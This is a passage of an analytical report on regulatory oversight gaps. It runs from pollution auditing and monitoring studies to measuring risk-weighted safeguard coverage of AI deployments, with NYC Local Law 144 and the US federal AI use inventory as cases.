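Under the old system, 29% of readings across all the pollutants measured falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where their pay did not depend on the client. The same people, with the same training and equipment, gave the regulator better information when they had less reason to please the plant, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

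More truthful reports also led to less pollution. About six months after the last audits, survey teams found that pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower. The fall seems to have come almost entirely from the dirtiest fifth or so of readings, although the estimates for individual parts of the range were imprecise. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. This pattern fits how the board punished plants. A plant far above the limit had the most to lose from an honest report, and it could escape the worst penalties by cutting its pollution a lot, even if it still exceeded the limit.

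The size of the fall is uncertain because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues thought the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had long records of violations and other samples from them were also dirty.

The experiment also can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got them as a package. There is some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy had its own effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell through the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. Random assignment and central payment probably have to be combined, because a plant that can pick its auditor can pick a lenient one, whoever pays the fee.

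The old audits removed hardly any risk, although a checklist would have given them credit for qualified auditors, workload limits and regular rotation. They helped least at the dirtiest plants, because an honest audit there would have made the biggest difference to what the regulator knew.

### Pollution on days without monitoring

A regulator can use instruments instead of auditors, who may want to please their clients. The EPA relies on thousands of air monitors to judge whether an area meets national air quality standards. Some run every day, but to save money others run only once every three, six or twelve days, on a public schedule.

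Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare air quality on days when monitors on the six-day schedule were on with days when they were off. A six-day cycle falls on every day of the week in turn and is unrelated to the weather, so air quality should be the same on average. Zou found that it was significantly worse when the monitors were off. The difference came from lower pollution on monitored days and was greatest during high-pollution periods, when cities were most at risk of violating the standards.

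Local governments may have caused some of this. Cities issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, and such warnings can lead people and businesses to cut back on driving or other polluting activities. Industry may also have contributed. The counties with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of mining or wood-product manufacturing, according to the American Economic Association's account of the research.

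The EPA's Office of Inspector General (2025) later used satellite and model data to examine whether intermittent monitoring had led to underreported pollution. Paul Bergstrand, who worked on the evaluation, gave the results in Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026). At sites that ran one day in three, fine-particle pollution was on average 9% higher on days when the monitors were off, compared with 4% higher at sites that were supposed to run daily.

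A 9% gap can change whether an area passes. If a monitor on the three-day schedule records an average of 10 units, and the air on the other two days averages 10.9, the true average is 10.6. With a limit of 10.5, the area would pass even though its true average is above the limit.

The gap at the daily sites is harder to interpret because those monitors were off for unplanned reasons. Smoke or a power cut might raise pollution and stop a monitor at the same time, or someone might switch a monitor off to avoid a bad reading. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) devised a way to detect deliberate shutdowns. Local governments publish alerts when they forecast bad air, so a monitor that collects fewer readings on alert days may be off because officials expected high readings. They found evidence of such shutdowns.

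There is less monitoring on days when pollution is higher. The EPA set the monitoring schedule without regard to risk, but monitored days became cleaner than unmonitored ones as polluters and cities adjusted to it. The schedule therefore helped determine which days were riskier, even though inherent risk is usually easiest to think of as fixed before anyone decides on safeguards.

The same thing could happen with Gujarat's audits. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls just for the day. OSHA's secret inspection lists were much harder to exploit.

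### Violations that inspectors overlook

Even a well-timed visit may not lead to a recorded violation, because inspectors have to decide whether what they see breaks the rules and whether to report it. In *Compliance Bias and Environmental (In)Justice*, Konisky and Reenock (2013) call the failure to detect firms that are breaking the rules "compliance bias" and ask whether it is more common in some communities than in others.

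Most research on unequal enforcement compares how often regulators inspect or punish firms in different places. Konisky's *Inequities in Enforcement?* made this comparison for poor and minority communities, using state enforcement of three federal pollution laws from 1985 to 2000. Such counts are useful, but a low count of penalties may mean that firms are obeying the rules, that inspectors are missing violations, or that the agency knows about violations and chooses not to punish them.

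Suppose two districts each have 100 factories, and inspectors visit all of them. In one district, 30 factories break the rules and inspectors catch 90% of them. In the other, 45 break the rules and inspectors catch 60%. Both districts record 27 violations, so they look equally safe in the official record. But the second district has 50% more violators, and 18 of them go undetected, compared with three in the first.

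To separate these possibilities, Konisky and Reenock used a method called detection-controlled estimation. It treats a recorded violation as the result of two events, each with its own probability:

*chance of a recorded violation = chance that the firm violates × chance that the inspector detects it*

The method estimates both probabilities together, with one equation for the firm's behaviour and another for the inspector's. It can separate them only if some factors affect one and not the other. For example, a factory's age might affect how often it breaks the rules but not how carefully an inspector looks, while an inspector's workload might affect only how carefully they look. If recorded violations are lower where inspectors are overworked, and the factories there are similar to those elsewhere, the method attributes the difference to poor detection.

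Konisky and Reenock applied this to state enforcement of the Clean Air Act and found that certain communities were vulnerable to compliance bias. The bias was weaker where the community was politically mobilised and where the agency had decentralised its enforcement authority. They argue that reporting a violation can harm an officer politically, but so can failing to report one when the community is paying attention. Organised residents may support pollution inspections in much the same way that unions seem to support complaints at work.

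This result is less certain than those of the Gujarat experiments. Nobody observed the undetected violations, so the estimate depends on choosing the right factors for each equation. If a factory pollutes more because it knows the local inspector is overworked, workload affects both the probability of a violation and the probability of detecting it, and the method can confuse the two. Research on the wider question is also divided. In a later conference paper, *Regulatory Enforcement, Riskscapes, and Environmental Justice* (2015), Konisky and Reenock acknowledged that some studies find differences by race or class in inspections and penalties, while others find few.

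Compliance bias means that inspectors miss pollution in some communities more than in others. This is also different from an inverse pattern, because a community with poor detection may have clean factories or dirty ones. The two coincide if the factories there are more dangerous to begin with, or become more dangerous because their owners learn that violations go unrecorded.

### When targeting works

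Regulators need information that the firms they oversee can't shape, and this matters more than the inspector's skill or the instrument's accuracy. Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution, and American air monitors generally worked when they were on. Both gave misleading results because polluters in Gujarat could pick their auditor and American polluters could look up the monitoring schedule. Gujarat's pollution board did better with its own rough suspicions, which were poor information but which the plants couldn't pay to change.

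Letting inspectors choose where to inspect makes use of what local officials know. Fixed or random rules ignore that knowledge, and in Gujarat they would have lost two-thirds of the pollution cuts per inspection. Konisky and Reenock also found less bias where enforcement authority was decentralised. Discretion does give inspectors room to favour some firms or neglect some places, and compliance bias suggests that neglect happens. But independently measuring what inspectors miss is a better check on them than removing their discretion.

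If a regulator reserves one visit in ten for plants chosen at random, the violations found there show how much its usual choices overlook. Random selection would be a poor way to spend the whole inspection budget, but these visits also provide records on plants for which a predictive model would otherwise have little data, and they mean that no plant can count on avoiding inspection. The visits must be unannounced, or they will measure only how plants behave when they expect an inspection.

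Good information still achieves little if penalties don't rise with the harm. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat seem to have responded most to honest audits because the board punished large violations hardest. If every violation had carried the same fine, a plant polluting at ten times the limit would have had little reason to cut to five times the limit, and might have looked for a cheaper way to keep the pollution out of the records.

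## How to measure a risk-weighted oversight gap

Researchers have to estimate both the danger of an AI deployment and the effect of its safeguards, because they can't take direct readings as pollution researchers could. They list the deployments, score the inherent risk and safeguard coverage of each, compute the gap, and then check how much errors in the list or the scores would change the result.

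### Listing the deployments

The list must include deployments that the rules exempt, because an exemption doesn't make them less dangerous. It must also include tools that their owners don't think of as AI.

Organisations can't be relied on to list their own systems. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* summarises a 2025 audit of state agencies by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor. Only the Department of Motor Vehicles had its own AI oversight policy, and it exempted its facial recognition system from review, although state guidelines counted such systems as AI. The Office for the Aging was unsure whether state policy covered its AI companion device for older people. In a later audit, the Comptroller found that New York City still relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they used, according to City & State (2026). Purchasing records and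 software licences could reveal some of the tools that agencies leave out.

Each entry should be a deployment, not a product. If a hospital uses one CV-ranking tool to shortlist surgeons and to sort applications for summer internships, those uses should be two entries.

### Scoring inherent risk

To score inherent risk, assessors estimate how much harm a deployment would do in a year without its safeguards. Suppose a hiring tool screens 20,000 applicants a year and, without safeguards, would wrongly reject 2% of them, or 400 people. Assessors multiply that number by a score for how bad each wrongful rejection is. At the same error rate, a tool that screens 500 applicants a year would wrongly reject 10. Where the evidence is thin, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number.

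The assessors should not benefit from a low score. Ideally, they also should not know what safeguards the deployment has, because knowing that a nurse reviews every change could make a hospital agent seem less dangerous than it is.

Counting past incidents looks like an easier way to score risk, but an incident appears in the records only if it got past the safeguards and somebody noticed it:

*expected recorded incidents = inherent risk × (1 − coverage) × chance of detection*

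Using incident counts as risk scores can make riskier deployments appear to have weaker safeguards even when no such pattern exists. Suppose two deployments each have an inherent risk of 10 incidents a year, with coverage of 0.9 and 0.5. If somebody notices every incident, the records will show one at the first deployment and five at the second. A researcher using these counts would rate the second deployment, which has weaker safeguards, as five times riskier, although its inherent risk is the same.

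Poor detection can cause the opposite mistake. If the second deployment has so little monitoring that staff notice only one incident in ten, it will record an average of half an incident a year and look safer than the first. Incident reports can still show what kinds of harm are possible and how severe they can be, but they are a poor way to rank deployments unless researchers can correct for both safeguards and detection.

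### Scoring coverage

A safeguard can be required by a rule, disclosed to the public, in place, or shown to work, and these are separate facts. A company might run a good test and keep the results private, or publish a policy that its staff ignore. Only safeguards that work reduce harm, so researchers who count required or disclosed safeguards in place of those shown to work should say so. Where the evidence allows, they should calculate the gap separately for each of the four categories.

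Testing a safeguard can be fairly simple. Suppose a nurse approves changes to medical records. The hospital could plant 100 wrong allergy entries in a copy of its records and ask her to review the copy at her normal pace. If she catches 30, and catching an error prevents the harm, her review has coverage of about 0.3 against that kind of error.

Adding up the coverage of several safeguards would overstate their effect. Suppose the hospital also has software that catches half of the wrong entries. If the nurse and the software miss errors independently, 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 of the errors get past both, and their combined coverage is 0.65. But if the nurse catches only errors that the software also catches, the combined coverage is just 0.5. The hospital has to test them together to measure their combined coverage.

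Coverage will often be unknown, which is different from being zero. A researcher can calculate the gap twice, once assuming that the untested deployment has no coverage and once assuming full coverage. The true gap lies between the two results.

### Calculating the gap

Let *r* be the inherent risk of a deployment and *s* its coverage. The risk-weighted oversight gap is

*gap = 1 − Σ(r × s) / Σr*

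where Σ means the sum over all deployments. The top of the fraction is the harm that safeguards remove, and the bottom is the harm there would be without them. The plain gap, which is 1 minus average coverage, counts every deployment equally.

The following numbers are invented.

| Deployment | Inherent risk (*r*) | Coverage (*s*) | Harm removed (*r × s*) | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
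| B | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| D | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| E | 10 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Total | 20 | | 8.3 | 11.7 |

Average coverage is 0.6, so the plain gap is 0.4. The weighted gap is 1 − 8.3/20, or 0.585. It is larger because half the risk is in deployment E, which has the weakest safeguards.

The difference between the two gaps depends on the covariance of risk and coverage, which is negative when coverage tends to be low where risk is high. By definition,

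*cov(r, s) = mean(r × s) − mean(r) × mean(s)*

Moving the last term to the other side and dividing by mean(*r*) gives

*Σ(r × s) / Σr = mean(s) + cov(r, s) / mean(r)*

The left side is risk-weighted coverage. Subtracting both sides from 1 gives

*weighted gap = plain gap − cov(r, s) / mean(r)*

The weighted gap is therefore larger than the plain gap exactly when the covariance is negative, meaning that riskier deployments tend to have weaker safeguards. In the example, mean(*r × s*) is 1.66 and mean(*r*) × mean(*s*) is 2.4, so the covariance is −0.74. Dividing by the mean risk of 4 gives −0.185, which equals the plain gap of 0.40 minus the weighted gap of 0.585.

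A large weighted gap alone doesn't show an inverse pattern. If all five deployments had coverage of 0.415, the weighted gap would still be 0.585, but so would the plain gap.

Economists use the same identity to study productivity. As Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, explain, an industry's average productivity, weighted by market share, equals the plain average across firms plus a term for the covariance between market share and productivity. They extended the method to firms that enter or leave the industry, and their formula for departing firms also shows what happens when a deployment becomes exempt:

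*rise in measured coverage = exempt deployment's share of risk × (coverage of the rest − its own coverage)*

If a regulator exempts deployment E and removes it from the list, the measured gap falls by 0.5 × (0.63 − 0.2), or 0.215, from 0.585 to 0.37, although no deployment has become safer. If E's owner then drops its safeguards because no rule requires them, the true gap across all five deployments rises to 0.685 while the measured gap stays at 0.37.

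The result also depends heavily on the risk score of the most dangerous deployment. If E's risk is really 40 rather than 10, the weighted gap is 0.714, while the plain gap is still 0.40. Assessors who underestimate only the largest risk will therefore distort the weighted gap. Doubling every score would not change it, because only the relative sizes of the risks matter.

If nobody knew E's coverage, the weighted gap could be anywhere from 0.185 to 0.685. Testing E would be more useful than testing the other four deployments more precisely.

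### When risk has only a label

Many organisations label risks "low", "medium" and "high" without attaching numbers. These labels are ordinal, meaning they rank risks without showing how far apart the levels are. Numbering them 1, 2 and 3 assumes that a high risk is three times a low one, but it could be a hundred times as large. Health research has the same problem, because patients often rate their own health as "good" or "poor". In *When the technical is also normative*, Contoyannis, Hurley and Walli-Attaei (2022) note that averages and differences of ordinal scores are not strictly valid.

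The choice of numbers can even reverse a comparison. Suppose two organisations each have one deployment at each level.

| | Coverage at low, medium and high risk | Gap if risks are 1, 2 and 3 | Gap if risks are 1, 10 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First organisation | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Second organisation | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

The first organisation looks better with one set of numbers and worse with the other. But its coverage falls at every step up in risk, so its weighted gap will be larger than its plain gap of 0.40 with any set of numbers that gives higher-risk labels higher values. We can therefore sometimes detect an inverse pattern from labels alone, even when we can't measure its size.

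A rank correlation also needs only an order. It compares each deployment's rank by risk with its rank by coverage, and runs from −1, when the two orders are exactly opposite, to 1, when they are the same. For deployments A to E it is −1. It would also be −1 if their coverage were 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87 and 0.86, even though their protection would then barely differ.

Health economists use the concentration index, which takes account of how much the second variable changes. They usually rank people by income and ask whether health is concentrated among the rich or the poor. O’Donnell, O’Neill and colleagues (2016), in *conindex*, a guide to software for calculating it, point out that the ranking variable can be ordinal. With deployments ranked from the least to the most risky, the index for coverage is

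*C = 2 × cov(s, R) / mean(s)*

where *R* is a deployment's position in the ranking as a fraction. For five deployments, the positions are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The index is negative when coverage is concentrated among the safer deployments, and in the example it is −0.23.

Because coverage can't exceed 1, a researcher could equally well apply the index to the uncovered share, 1 − *s*, but the result would change from −0.23 to 0.34. Suppose another organisation has the same five risks and coverage of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.90. Its index is −0.02 for coverage, which makes it much more equal than the first organisation, but 0.40 for the uncovered share, which makes it less equal.

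O'Donnell and colleagues describe two corrected versions, the Erreygers index and the Wagstaff index, that have the same magnitude either way. For a variable that runs from 0 to 1, the Erreygers index is 8 × cov(*s*, *R*), which is −0.54 for the first organisation and −0.06 for the second. The Wagstaff index is −0.57 for the first and −0.42 for the second, which makes the second organisation look nearly as unequal as the first.

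Choosing between the Erreygers and Wagstaff indices involves a value judgement. The Erreygers index reflects absolute differences in coverage, while the Wagstaff index also gives weight to proportional differences, such as when the uncovered share of the riskiest deployment is ten times that of the safest. Researchers often pay little attention to this choice. Contoyannis and colleagues reviewed health studies from 2015 to 2017 and found 40 that used measures with upper and lower limits. Only half mentioned that such limits can change the range of the index.

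Measures based on ranks can also miss a single very dangerous deployment. If A to E had coverage of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4, both the rank correlation and the concentration index would be zero. The weighted gap would be 0.45, compared with a plain gap of 0.40, entirely because of E. Coverage would rise with risk from A to D, so it would be misleading to say that riskier deployments generally have weaker safeguards, even though the riskiest one has the weakest. Researchers should report both the rank-based measures and the weighted gap, and recalculate them without the riskiest deployment to see whether the pattern depends on it.

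### What the same budget could achieve

A gap shows how much risk is left, but not whether spending the same money differently would have reduced it. Targeting efficiency does:

*targeting efficiency = harm averted / the most harm the same budget could avert*

OSHA's programme gives a rough idea of the scale. Its inspections would have prevented about 2.2 times as many injuries if it had targeted them using the best rule researchers tested, so its targeting efficiency was at most about 45%.

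For deployments A to E, suppose a point of coverage takes the same resources everywhere. The five coverage scores add up to 3.0, enough to cover the three riskiest deployments completely. That would avert 10 + 4 + 3 = 17 units of harm, while the actual safeguards avert 8.3. Targeting efficiency is 8.3/17, or about 49%.

But a point of coverage may cost much more at a dangerous deployment. Checking ten times as many decisions could take ten times as many reviewers. If the cost of coverage rises in proportion to inherent risk, a dollar prevents the same amount of harm at every deployment, and the targeting efficiency of the same five deployments is 100%. Riskier deployments would still have weaker safeguards, but no money would be wasted. Moving money from A to E would not reduce the total harm, so the owner of E would have to spend more, make E less dangerous, or stop using it.

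Targeting efficiency is the hardest of these measures to calculate because it requires knowing what safeguards would have done where nobody installed them. For most AI deployments, the best available evidence will support at most an estimate of the gap.

### New York City's hiring law

Official records can easily miss gaps in coverage, as New York City's experience with Local Law 144 shows. The law, which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor test each tool for racial and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they use it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

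The audits report impact ratios. If a tool advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio far below 0.8 can still comply.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, as a job seeker might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The employers searched were mostly ones that recruit Cornell University graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers sent only after someone applied.

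Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so the low numbers do not show that most employers broke it. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties because one says it gives the score slightly less weight. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

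An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided that it is exempt, or doesn't use such a tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance." Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted audits. The share of employers required to post an audit that had done so could be anywhere from 5%, if none of the others was exempt, to 100%, if all of them were, and the public evidence can't narrow that range.

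The city's enforcement did little to narrow the gap. In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account, reports that the department had reviewed the posted bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. If all 17 are real and include the one the city found, the city detected about 6% of the violations.

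This comparison excluded employers that had posted nothing. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) explains that the city took the 32 companies from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The potential violations concerned matters such as the quality of the bias audits and the independence of the auditors. Companies that hid their tools altogether could have been worse, but neither review would have found them.

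The department relied mainly on complaints, but the very few it received are a poor measure of how many employers broke the law. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Job seekers also can't complain about a tool they don't know an employer is using.

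The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints and closer review of bias audits. But Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells such audits, report that the department declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up ways of finding violations that nobody had complained about. Without those steps, the city still won't have the evidence to tell whether non-compliance is widespread.

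### What the published audits leave out

Even a published audit may reveal little about whether a hiring tool is fair. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits and collected 116 from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. The law does not cover all such software, so the difference does not measure violations.

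Many of the audits lacked demographic data for some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.9. If another 40 applicants didn't state their sex, and all were women the tool rejected, the true ratio would be 0.64. Some audits also used test data instead of records from the tool's actual use.

For tools that score applicants, the law requires auditors to report how many people in each group scored above the median, but employers may care only about the top scores. If half the men and half the women are above the median, the impact ratio is 1, even if the ten applicants the employer interviews are all men.

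Merging data can hide bias too. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises official guidance that appears to let auditors merge results across jobs and even employers. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women for one job, and 25 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for another. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.5, but the merged data give a ratio of 1.

Employers also have a reason to publish only good results, since a bad ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. In interviews for a related study, though, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that mark. Some said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published audits therefore probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are, and they don't show whether the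 tools with the most influence over people's careers get better or worse checks.

### A random audit

A random audit could find what complaints and voluntary disclosure miss. The city would choose employers by lottery from tax or payroll records, so an employer could not avoid selection by posting nothing or declaring itself exempt. The city would require each one to list all the software it uses in hiring, including tools it thinks the law doesn't cover, and to explain why it thinks so.

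The lottery shouldn't give every employer the same chance. A few very large employers may account for much of the risk, and a simple draw could miss them all. The city could audit the 100 employers that screen the most applicants and draw another 300 at random from the rest. If there were 30,000 others, each of those 300 would stand for 100 employers. Weighting each deployment by *w*, the number it stands for, gives an estimate for the whole city:

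*estimated gap = 1 − Σ(w × r × s) / Σ(w × r)*

Auditors would then decide whether the law covers each tool, how much harm it could do and how well its safeguards work, without first seeing the employer's classification. They would calculate impact ratios for each job from real applicants' records. Those records should come from a period before the employer knew about the audit, because the pollution studies showed that behaviour can change on days when people expect to be measured. A second team should repeat some of the assessments, since the Comptroller's results show how differently two reviewers can judge the same companies.

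Comparing the findings with the city's ordinary enforcement records would show whether those records are biased. The numbers below are invented.

| | Lower-risk employers | Higher-risk employers |
|---|---|---|
| Violators known from ordinary enforcement | 10% | 5% |
| Violators found by the random audit | 12% | 40% |
| Share of violators that ordinary enforcement detects | 83% | 12.5% |

The random audit would show that higher-risk employers comply much less than lower-risk ones and that the city catches few of the higher-risk violators. Ordinary enforcement alone would suggest that higher-risk employers comply better.

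Small samples would limit what the audit could establish. If auditors checked 60 randomly chosen higher-risk employers and found no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 5%. The results would also depend on how the assessors scored inherent risk, so the city should publish the scores and show how the results change under reasonable alternatives.

The city may now be better able to carry out such an audit. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Local Law 144 gave the department no power to start its own investigations, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it could act without a complaint. According to the law firm WilmerHale's warning to clients, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has since gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division. The commissioner can issue subpoenas, which could help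 the department get records from employers that refuse to provide them. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, and that study could use the same random sample of employers.

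## High-impact AI in US federal agencies

US federal agencies, like New York's employers, decide for themselves whether a tool falls under the rules for risky AI. But agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, with a risk label for each one. For high-impact uses already in operation, they must also report the status of each safeguard. Outsiders can see many of the uses that agencies chose to exempt, which they can't do in New York.

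### The rule and its exceptions

Vought's memorandum, known as M-25-21, gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to carry out its minimum practices for every high-impact use or stop using the AI. Some of the practices are demanding. An agency must write an impact assessment that sets out the expected benefits, examines the data behind the tool and considers its effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. Others leave more room for judgement. For instance, agencies must offer people human review and a chance to appeal, but only "when appropriate".

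An agency can keep using a tool without completing all the practices in any of these cases:

- The agency decides that the use isn't high-impact. If the use is in one of the fifteen categories that Vought presumed to be high-impact, an official must explain the decision in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.
- The tool is in a pilot of "limited scale and duration". The chief AI officer must certify the pilot, and people should be able to opt out where possible. Vought set no maximum size or length.
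- The chief AI officer grants a waiver because a practice would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and report it to the White House within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

A waiver is the most visible of these exceptions because the agency has to admit that a high-impact use lacks a safeguard. If the agency instead decides that the use isn't high-impact, it has no missing safeguard to report.

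The rule leaves out AI in national security systems, and neither the Defense Department nor the intelligence agencies have to list their uses.

### What the inventory contains

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, combines the agencies' lists into one file. The 2025 file has 3,611 uses, and agencies labelled 445 of them, or 12%, high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally built from that file, lists 1,040 uses in operation, 440 pilots, 1,479 uses still in development or procurement, and 314 retired uses. The file understates the number of low-risk uses because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies report twenty kinds of everyday use, such as drafting documents and sorting email, as a group.

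Published growth rates differ because they start from different totals for 2024. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives growth of 105%, from 1,757 uses. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), by the Washington think tank Brookings, gives 69%. The lower figure is better because the final total in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* was 2,133. The 1,757 figure probably comes from an early count that left out the Justice Department. MeriTalk, a technology news site, at first reported that only Health and Human Services and Veterans Affairs had more than 200 uses, but Justice's final count was 240.

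Even the 69% increase overstates how fast agencies are adopting AI. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425. A NASA spokeswoman attributed the jump to changes in reporting, including the addition of previously unlisted research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the total rose by 51%.

The two sources also differ on the number of agencies. Government Executive reports 56 and Brookings reports 41. The higher number may include agencies that told OMB they had no individual uses to list.

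The share of uses that agencies consider risky varies enormously. In 2024, under President Biden, the equivalent labels were "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting".

| Agency | Rights- or safety-impacting, 2024 | High-impact, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 145 of 229 (63%) | 215 of 367 (59%) |
| Justice | 124 of 240 (52%) | 114 of 314 (36%) |
| Homeland Security | 34 of 183 (19%) | 55 of 238 (23%) |
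| Energy | 3 of 79 (4%) | 29 of 340 (9%) |
| Health and Human Services | 4 of 271 (1%) | 2 of 447 (0.4%) |
| NASA | 0 of 18 | 1 of 425 (0.2%) |
| All agencies | 351 of 2,133 (16%) | 445 of 3,611 (12%) |

Some of this variation reflects what the agencies do. Veterans Affairs treats patients in its own hospitals, while most of NASA's AI is still in research. Health and Human Services listed 89 health and medical uses but labelled only two uses of any kind high-impact, which is harder to explain. The Small Business Administration identified none, although applications for federal loans are on Vought's list of presumed high-impact uses. Its inspector general has since called for better classification of such uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

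Within a single department, high-impact labels can match risk better. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that Homeland Security labelled 35 of its law enforcement uses high-impact. Brookings counted 86 law enforcement uses at the department, so 41% of them were labelled high-impact, compared with 13% of its other uses.

### What agencies reported about safeguards

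Agencies had to answer nine questions about safeguards for every high-impact use in operation. Brookings found that some of the required information was missing for more than 85% of these uses. A blank shows only that the agency did not report a safeguard, which may still exist. AI Analytics sorted the answers to eight of the questions for all 445 high-impact uses, including pilots and tools in development.

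| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Feedback from users and public | 47 | 81 | 0 | 317 |

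Some blanks are legitimate, because OMB required answers only for uses in full operation. But the blanks make it almost impossible to estimate the overall level of protection. Agencies had finished testing somewhere between 10% of the 445 uses, if they had tested none of those with a blank entry, and 82%, if they had tested all of them.

Agencies answered the question about testing for 127 uses, and had finished testing 45 of them. Vought's rule calls for testing before deployment, but most of the other 82 were presumably already in operation, since agencies didn't have to answer the question for uses that weren't.

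Appeal processes were the rarest safeguard, and agencies disagreed about when one is needed. Mobile Fortify is an app that immigration officers use to photograph a person's face and search government records for a match. AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* lists two parts of Homeland Security that use the app. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) marked the appeal question "Not Applicable", while Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) reported that it was still setting up an appeal process.

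That list covers the 115 high-impact uses for which agencies named a vendor, 99 of them in operation, and allows a rough comparison by agency and purpose. Justice had an appeal process in place for none of its 51 uses in operation, and Homeland Security had one for 10 of its 33. Across all agencies, the share of uses in operation with an appeal process was 10% for law enforcement and between 20% and 25% for other purposes.

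Much of the difference between law enforcement and other tools comes from Justice, which had no finished appeal process for its medical and office tools either. Without Justice, the shares with a finished process are 25% for law enforcement and 30% to 35% for other purposes, a small gap for so few uses. Law enforcement tools can lead to people losing their liberty, so a larger gap could suggest that riskier tools get weaker safeguards. The list also includes hardly any of Veterans Affairs' 215 high-impact uses.

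The inventory can't show how safeguards vary with risk across all federal AI, because agencies don't have to report safeguards for uses they consider low-impact. A face-matching tool with half its safeguards unfinished may have weaker protection than an office chatbot, or the chatbot may have had no testing at all. Agencies also don't rank their high-impact uses by risk. OMB could fill part of this gap by asking agencies the same nine questions about a random sample of their other uses, particularly those they had presumed to be high-impact and then exempted.

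### How uses lose the high-impact label

Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses that appeared under the same agency and name in both 2024 and 2025. Of those with a higher-risk label in 2024, 175 still had one in 2025 and 32 did not. Another eight gained one, including tools for health care billing and diagnosis. The number of matched uses with a higher-risk label therefore fell 12%, from 207 to 183.

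This may understate the amount of relabelling. The 2024 inventory had 351 higher-risk uses, so 144 had no match. Agencies had retired some and may have renamed others, but not every agency keeps the permanent identification numbers researchers would need to tell the difference.

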